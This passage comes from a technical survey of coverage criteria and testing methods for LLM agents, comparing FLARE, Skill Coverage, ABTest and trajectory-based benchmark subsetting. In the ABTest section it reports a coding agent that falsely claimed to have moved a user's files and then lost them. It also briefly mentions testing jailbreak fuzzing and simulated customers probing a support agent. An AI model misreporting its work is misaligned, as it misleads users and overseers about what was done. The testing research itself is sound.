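| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | Prompt coverage | 52 | 39 (57%) |

Tambon and colleagues found about two and a half times as many faults using prompt coverage. They describe this as over 30% more, but the difference is 31 to 34 percentage points.

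Much of this advantage may come from what the test writer was given. A model that works from a faulty program may copy the program's mistake into the expected answer, which would explain why the code-guided tests triggered 54 faults on HumanEval+ but detected only 16. The prompt-guided writer was given the requirements, which describe the right answer whether or not the uncovered ones are marked. A fair test of the criterion would give the writer the same prompt with no marks, or with marks on random requirements, but the paper reports no such run.

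The programs were also short, and their prompts had clear requirements. An industrial specification may be much harder to split into sentences that a test can cover. The measuring model must be open, because the tool changes its attention, but the model that writes the program can be closed.

### The reason for a tool call

Listing an agent's parts helps developers find the ones they have not tested, but a part counts as covered no matter what led the agent to use it. Bhardwaj, who notes that tool coverage ignores how an agent uses a tool, relies on boundary coverage to add variety. But boundary coverage depends on the values in a call, not on the reason for making it.

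Suppose a customer gives someone else's order number and claims that the mug arrived broken. The agent finds the order, refunds £20 and sends an email. This run covers the same tools and harness branches as the honest request, and the permission check allows the refund because it is below £100. A tester could catch the mistake by checking who received the money. But that check would pass if the agent refunded a mug that really was broken only because the customer had threatened to leave a bad review. To notice the bad reason, a tester has to examine the messages and tool results that led to the call. Criteria based on legal paths try to do this, as do criteria based on the constraints in an agent's written instructions, such as the one *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes.

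## Coverage of what agents do across whole trajectories, since 2025

To judge why an agent made a tool call, a tester has to examine the trajectory, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. Trajectories have no fixed length, and the same request can produce a different one each time. A coverage criterion therefore has to define when two trajectories count as the same behaviour.

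### When two runs count as the same

Suppose two customers of the online shop each report a broken £20 mug. In one run, the agent finds the order, refunds it and sends an email. In the other, it asks for a photograph and looks up the order twice before doing the same. If runs count as the same behaviour only when their sequences of steps are identical, these are two behaviours, and nearly every further run will add another. Even with three tools and at most ten calls, there are 88,572 possible sequences of calls, ignoring any differences in what the agent writes. If runs count as the same behaviour whenever they use the same tools, these two are one behaviour, but a run that refunds a customer who lied about the order also counts as that behaviour.

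A tester can measure an agent's coverage with a list of behaviours and a rule for identifying which of them a trajectory shows. As with code, coverage is the fraction of the list that appears in at least one trajectory. If the list and the rule stay fixed, adding trajectories never lowers coverage, and their order doesn't affect it. For ordinary code, the list comes from the program, and an instrumented run records which items were executed. For agents, a language model often writes the list, applies the rule, or does both.

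| Approach | Two runs match if | Source of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Legal paths | The agents take their turns in equivalent orders | The system's code and prompts |
| Constraints | They test the same instructions | Written instructions for the agent |
| Failure patterns | They test the same workflow and operation | Users' bug reports |
| Learned similarity | A model gives them similar vectors | No list |

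### Legal paths through a group of agents

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a coverage-guided fuzzer for systems of cooperating agents. Its main example, ShortsMaker, produces short videos with four agents: a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. The configuration did not let any agent speak twice in a row, so the director could not end the run after making the video and got stuck in a loop. An ordinary fuzzer that looks only for crashes could miss this.

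FLARE works as follows.

1. A language model reads the code and prompts and writes a specification. This covers how the agents depend on one another, how a run should end, what each agent should do and how it should use its tools.
2. A language model also lists the possible behaviours. One list contains each agent's tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing for three turns, looping after the work is finished, and drifting away from the assigned task. The other contains every legal order in which the agents can take turns.
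3. The fuzzer picks a seed, which consists of a user request, the agents' settings and their starting order. It leaves the request alone, because a new request could make the specification wrong. It may change one agent's model or temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the agents can speak in any order, it may also shuffle them.
4. It runs the system, and a language model matches the log against both lists.
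5. If the run covered anything new on either list, the fuzzer becomes more likely to pick that seed and that type of mutation again. Otherwise it becomes less likely to.
6. When the time is up, one model searches condensed logs for violations of the specification and another checks its findings.

Coverage within agents is the share of the first list that the tests reach, and coverage between agents is the share of legal orders that they reach. Before comparing orders, FLARE merges consecutive messages from one agent and ignores the order of independent steps. ShortsMaker has a fixed sequence of turns, so it has one legal order and its coverage between agents can only be 0% or 100%. If its agents could speak freely, it would have two legal orders, because the voice actor and the graphic designer could go in either order.

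A system that never misbehaves cannot reach full coverage when the list includes misbehaviour, so Hui and colleagues also report coverage without those items. They tested 16 applications of 80 to 550 lines and compared FLARE with LLM-Fuzzer, which was designed to find jailbreak prompts, and with two ordinary fuzzers for Python programs.

| | FLARE | LLM-Fuzzer | Frelatage | PythonFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
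| Coverage between agents | 96.9% | 84.4% | 87.4% | 71.9% |
| Coverage within agents | 91.4% | 90.1% | 82.1% | 79.1% |
| The same, without misbehaviour | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Crashes found | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Other failures found | 56 | Could not detect | Could not detect | Could not detect |

FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both covered every intended task in every application, so this part of the measure could not distinguish them. Hui and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage within agents and attributed this to the simplicity of current applications. FLARE led LLM-Fuzzer by 12.5 percentage points in coverage between agents, equivalent to two of the 16 applications.

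The percentages also suggest that the denominator differed between tools. On an application that writes financial reports, coverage within agents was 95% for FLARE, 86.7% for LLM-Fuzzer, 92.3% for Frelatage and 94.1% for PythonFuzz. These figures fit 19 of 20 behaviours, 13 of 15, 12 of 13 and 16 of 17, respectively. If the list of behaviours differed between tools, small differences in coverage mean little.

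Of the 56 failures that were not crashes, 25 concerned an agent's own task, 16 its use of tools, 11 the end of the run and 4 the order of turns. In one, an agent that was supposed to analyse property listings in Rome analysed listings in Milan instead. These results support checking logs against a specification, but they are not evidence for the coverage feedback, because the other fuzzers could not detect such failures. The paper reports no unguided baseline and does not state its test budget. The fuzzer's mutations may also have caused some of the failures. If an agent fails only after the fuzzer switches it to another model, the developers' own version may work correctly.

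When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in FLARE, coverage fell from 91.4% to 81.6% within agents and from 96.9% to 90.6% between agents, while the number of non-crash failures rose from 56 to 67. The fall within agents is more than seven times FLARE's lead over LLM-Fuzzer on the same measure. The new model both wrote the lists and matched the logs to them, so either task could have caused the change. Three of the researchers checked the specifications by hand and found 61 of 64 parts correct with GPT-4.1, but the paper reports no similar check of the matching.

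### Constraints from written instructions

Developers also give agents skills, which are documents of reusable instructions for a kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. *Skill Coverage* turns each testable instruction into a constraint with a condition and a required behaviour. For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas. A trajectory covers the constraint if the condition arises, whether or not the agent complies. If the agent calculates the values in Python and pastes them in, it fails, but the trajectory still covers the constraint, just as a failing test covers the lines of code it runs.

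This makes some of the reasons for an action testable. For the shop agent, a constraint could require that when a customer threatens to leave a bad review, the agent decides on the refund only from the condition of the goods. Only a run with such a threat would cover this constraint. Like code coverage, though, the criterion cannot reveal a rule that nobody wrote down.

The study used SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with 202 skills. A language model proposed constraints from the skills, and human auditors removed background remarks, merged duplicates and split compound instructions. This left 4,283 constraints. Because some tasks share skills, one round of the benchmark involves 5,298 task-constraint pairs.

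DeepSeek V4 Flash was the judge. For each pair, it read the constraint and the visible trajectory, then decided whether the condition had arisen and, if so, whether the agent had passed. A pass required concrete evidence, such as a tool call or the contents of a file, and not just the agent's own claim that it had followed the instruction.

Before using the judge on the whole benchmark, the researchers compared its judgments with people's on a sample of 359 pairs. The table gives the rate of agreement, followed by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

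| Labels compared | Covered or not | Not covered, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 98.1% (κ = 0.96) | 95.5% (κ = 0.92) |
| Judge and people | 88.6% (κ = 0.77) | 81.9% (κ = 0.70) |

Five combinations of agent and model then attempted every task three times. Average coverage ranged from 38.7% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to 45.5% for OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Claude Code solved 53% of the tasks and OpenHands 40%. A higher success rate therefore does not guarantee that the tasks exercised more of the instructions.

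The study averages coverage over runs instead of taking the union, so its figures do not establish the researchers' conclusion that the benchmark leaves more than half of the documented behaviour untested. Suppose a skill has two constraints, and one run covers only the first while another covers only the second. The study would report 50%, although the two runs together covered both constraints. Coverage of the whole benchmark could therefore be considerably higher than the reported figures. An average can also fall when a tester adds a run, so this version of the measure is not monotonic.

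The labels may also help developers improve a skill. For tasks that an agent had failed, the researchers rewrote the skill to emphasize instructions the agent had violated, without adding new information. On average, 16.0% of new attempts at these tasks succeeded, ranging from 7.0% for OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 30.7% for Codex with GPT-5.5. The effect of the rewriting is unknown, because some failed tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway and the researchers did not rerun the tasks with the original skills for comparison. They also did not compare tests chosen by coverage with tests chosen at random.

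A tester can use an uncovered constraint to decide what to test next. For a customer service agent, the tester could have another language model play a customer who tries to create the missing condition, for instance by asking for someone else's address. Coverage could be measured as a fraction of the company's policies, of customer intents, or of pairs of the two. With 20 policies and 15 intents, there are 300 pairs, some of them impossible. The simulated customer may not follow its instructions, so the tester should count a policy as covered only if the conversation tested it, not merely because the instructions mentioned it. The simulation also adds a second source of variation between runs.

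### Judge errors and repeated runs

A judge can miss behaviour that occurred or give credit for behaviour that did not. For a single run, the effect on coverage is

measured coverage = true coverage · (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true coverage) · false credit rate

If a judge misses 10% of covered items and wrongly credits 10% of uncovered ones, a true coverage of 40% gives a measured coverage of 36% + 6%, or 42%, so the errors almost cancel out. A true coverage of 5% gives a measured coverage of 14%, because the judge has many more uncovered items to credit by mistake.

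In *Skill Coverage*, the judge and the people disagreed about coverage on 41 of the 359 pairs. If every disagreement were a judge error in the same direction, measured coverage would be off by 11.4 percentage points, more than the 6.9 points separating the highest and lowest of the five combinations. Errors split evenly between the two directions would cancel out, but the paper does not report the split. All 359 trajectories came from Codex, and the judge may make different errors on other agents' logs.

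False credit inflates coverage more when a tester takes the union over many runs, because an item credited in any run stays covered. Suppose a judge wrongly credits each untested constraint in 10% of runs, independently across runs. After three runs it will have credited 27% of the untested constraints at least once, and after ten runs 65%. A tester can limit this by having a person confirm the evidence the first time the judge marks an item as covered.

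Repeated runs are still necessary because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Three runs have a 49% chance of showing a behaviour that appears in 20% of runs, but only a 14% chance of showing one that appears in 5%. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour. Two test suites are therefore comparable only if each was run the same number of times.

### Patterns from users' failure reports

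Testers can start by listing situations in which agents have already gone wrong, rather than what an agent should do. *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 problem reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In one report, a user asked Gemini CLI to move some files into a folder. The agent said it had already moved them, found that it had not, and eventually told the user that it had lost the files.

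From the reports, the team extracted 47 workflows, such as attempting an operation and then verifying the result, and 128 operations, such as organizing files. Pairing each workflow with each operation gives 6,016 combinations. A language model kept the 647 pairs in which the operation fitted naturally into the workflow and a failure would be visible. It then wrote one test for each pair, using the code of Click, a Python library for building command-line programs.

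One of these tests tells the agent to run some existing tests and save two reports, then delete one report and check that the other is still there. In a recorded run, the agent deleted the report but then ran the tests again, which recreated the deleted report. A check that looked only for the delete command would have missed the problem.

Dai and colleagues ran all 647 tests once on each of five combinations of agent and model, or 3,235 runs in total. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 possible anomalies. Two researchers reviewed each one and confirmed 642, or 40.8%. They classed 134 as critical and 368 as minor, and the remaining 140 were failures to produce the expected result. The share of flags confirmed ranged from 23.1% for Claude Code with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 59.9% for Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Claude Code with Claude 3.5 Haiku had the most flags (376) but the fewest confirmed anomalies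 (87), so the automatic count alone would have ranked the agents differently.

The team reran the tests that had revealed critical anomalies, and over 90% of the anomalies appeared again. They did not report reruns for less serious anomalies. Codex had 18 critical anomalies with one model and 8 with the other. Only one test produced a critical anomaly with both, so results from one model are a poor guide to where another will fail.

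ABTest is presented as a fuzzing framework, but it has no feedback loop and reports no coverage value. It runs every item on its list once. Other test suites could use its 647 pairs as a coverage denominator, with the advantage that the pairs come from real failures. However, the list favours failures that users notice and report, and all the tests used one code repository. About 20% of the runs produced a confirmed anomaly, but ABTest did not run ordinary or randomly generated tasks for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the patterns.

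### Typical trajectories for a smaller benchmark

Learned similarity requires neither the list nor the judge. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose a small part of a benchmark that would predict an agent's result on the whole. The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real software issues, and a full run used between 335 million and 945 million tokens. The method needs at least one earlier full run.

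1. It groups the issues by how many of the earlier runs solved them.
2. It removes words from the trajectories that reveal the outcome, such as "passed", or the name of the software project.
3. An embedding model turns each step into a vector of 768 numbers, so that steps with similar meanings have similar vectors.
4. For each trajectory, the method joins five vectors: the average of the steps, their standard deviation, and the first, middle and last steps.
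5. From each group, it selects the issues whose trajectories are closest to the group's average.

Developers then run later versions of the agent on only the selected issues. The table compares this method with choosing issues completely at random and with choosing them at random from the same groups. It gives the typical error in the estimated share of solved issues, in percentage points. One set of runs kept the same agent framework but changed its model or settings, and the other also changed the framework.

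| Share of issues run | What changed | Random | Random within groups | Closest to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Model or settings | 10.9 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 5% | Framework | 10.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10% | Model or settings | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 10% | Framework | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 30% | Model or settings | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 30% | Framework | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement over random choice comes from grouping issues by past results, which requires no trajectories. The embeddings reduce the error by up to another 0.7 points, but this advantage disappears for larger subsets when the framework changes. They also protect against an unlucky selection. With 10% of the issues and a changed model, the largest error in any comparison was 8.6 points for the embedding method, compared with 9.6 points for a typical random draw within groups and 15.9 for a draw at the 95th percentile.

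The comparison is fair in token use, since the selected 10% of issues used 10.5% of the tokens. Ayyad and colleagues evaluated the methods on 1,000 sets of 250 issues for each type of change, but the evidence is narrow because they drew all the sets from the same 500 issues and from only six or seven full runs.

This method keeps the most typical trajectories, whereas a fuzzer such as TensorFuzz keeps inputs whose activations are far from those it has stored. Ayyad and colleagues also tried selecting trajectories as far apart as possible, which is closer to the idea of coverage. With 10% of the issues, this did no better than choosing at random within groups when the model changed, and slightly worse when the framework changed. A subset that predicts the average well may leave out the unusual runs in which a new failure would appear, and the researchers warn that theirs may miss such runs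 when the agent's design changes.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

A list of behaviours can be incomplete, and measures based on learned similarity don't use one. Testers can still estimate how much they have missed from how often each kind of behaviour appeared. Marcel Böhme, a fuzzing researcher, has compared fuzzing to a biologist's search for new species, where each run is like an animal caught at random and each kind of behaviour is like a species. If many kinds of behaviour have appeared only once, there are probably others yet to find.

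Let *f*₁ be the number of kinds that appeared in exactly one of *n* independent runs. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind is

chance of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

If 12 kinds appeared exactly once each in 200 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. Suppose each run shows one kind. Then exactly 12 of the 200 runs showed a kind that would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199, and the next run should have about the same chance of showing a new one. If a run can show several kinds, the tester instead counts the runs that contain at least one kind seen in no other run.

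AgentAssay's formula for estimating the number of possible paths can also estimate the total number of kinds, including those not yet seen. Suppose the 200 runs showed 40 kinds, with 12 appearing once and six appearing twice. The estimate is 40 + 12²/(2 · 6), or 52, so about 12 kinds remain unseen. Together they account for 6% of runs, so each would appear about once in 200 runs on average. These estimates are rough because they depend on so few rare kinds. A standard approximation puts the 95% range for the 6% figure at about 1% to 11%.

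The 6% is the estimated chance that the next run will show a new kind of behaviour, which may be harmless. If no run has failed so far, and the tester always classes failures separately from acceptable behaviour, a failure in the next run would be a new kind of behaviour, so its estimated chance is at most 6%.

The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides behaviour into kinds. If every exact sequence of messages is its own kind, almost every kind appears once and the estimate is close to 100%. Judge errors also affect the estimate, because a single mistaken label looks like a rare behaviour. Four such mistakes in the example would raise *f*₁ from 12 to 16 and the estimate from 6% to 8%.

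The runs must also be independent draws from the same source. Suppose a tester runs 20 tasks ten times each, and each task always produces its own kind of behaviour. Every kind appears ten times, so *f*₁ is zero and the estimate is 0%, even though a new task would probably produce a new kind. Repeating tasks shows only how much the agent varies on those tasks.

Guided search deliberately breaks the assumption of independence, because it uses the result of one run to choose the next. Suppose that after the 200 random runs, a fuzzer mutates the 12 inputs that produced rare kinds, five times each. The 60 extra runs produce ten of the rare kinds again and no new ones. Only two kinds have now appeared exactly once, so the formula gives 2/260, or 0.8%. The estimate fell only because the fuzzer returned to kinds it had already found. The chance that an ordinary request will produce an unseen kind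 is the same as before, since the fuzzer has not discovered any.

The estimate can also be too high. Mutating an unusual input may lead to a group of strange behaviours that ordinary users would almost never trigger, and each behaviour seen only once raises the estimate. FLARE has this problem because it changes its choice of seeds and mutations after each run. The formula does not suit ABTest either, because it works through a fixed list.

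A tester can avoid the problem by using guided search to look for failures and then a separate random sample to measure what the search missed. The sample should consist of requests drawn from real use, given to an unchanged version of the agent, with no feedback from one run to the next. If 8 of 200 such runs show a kind of behaviour that the guided search never found, such behaviour occurs in about 4% of ordinary runs.
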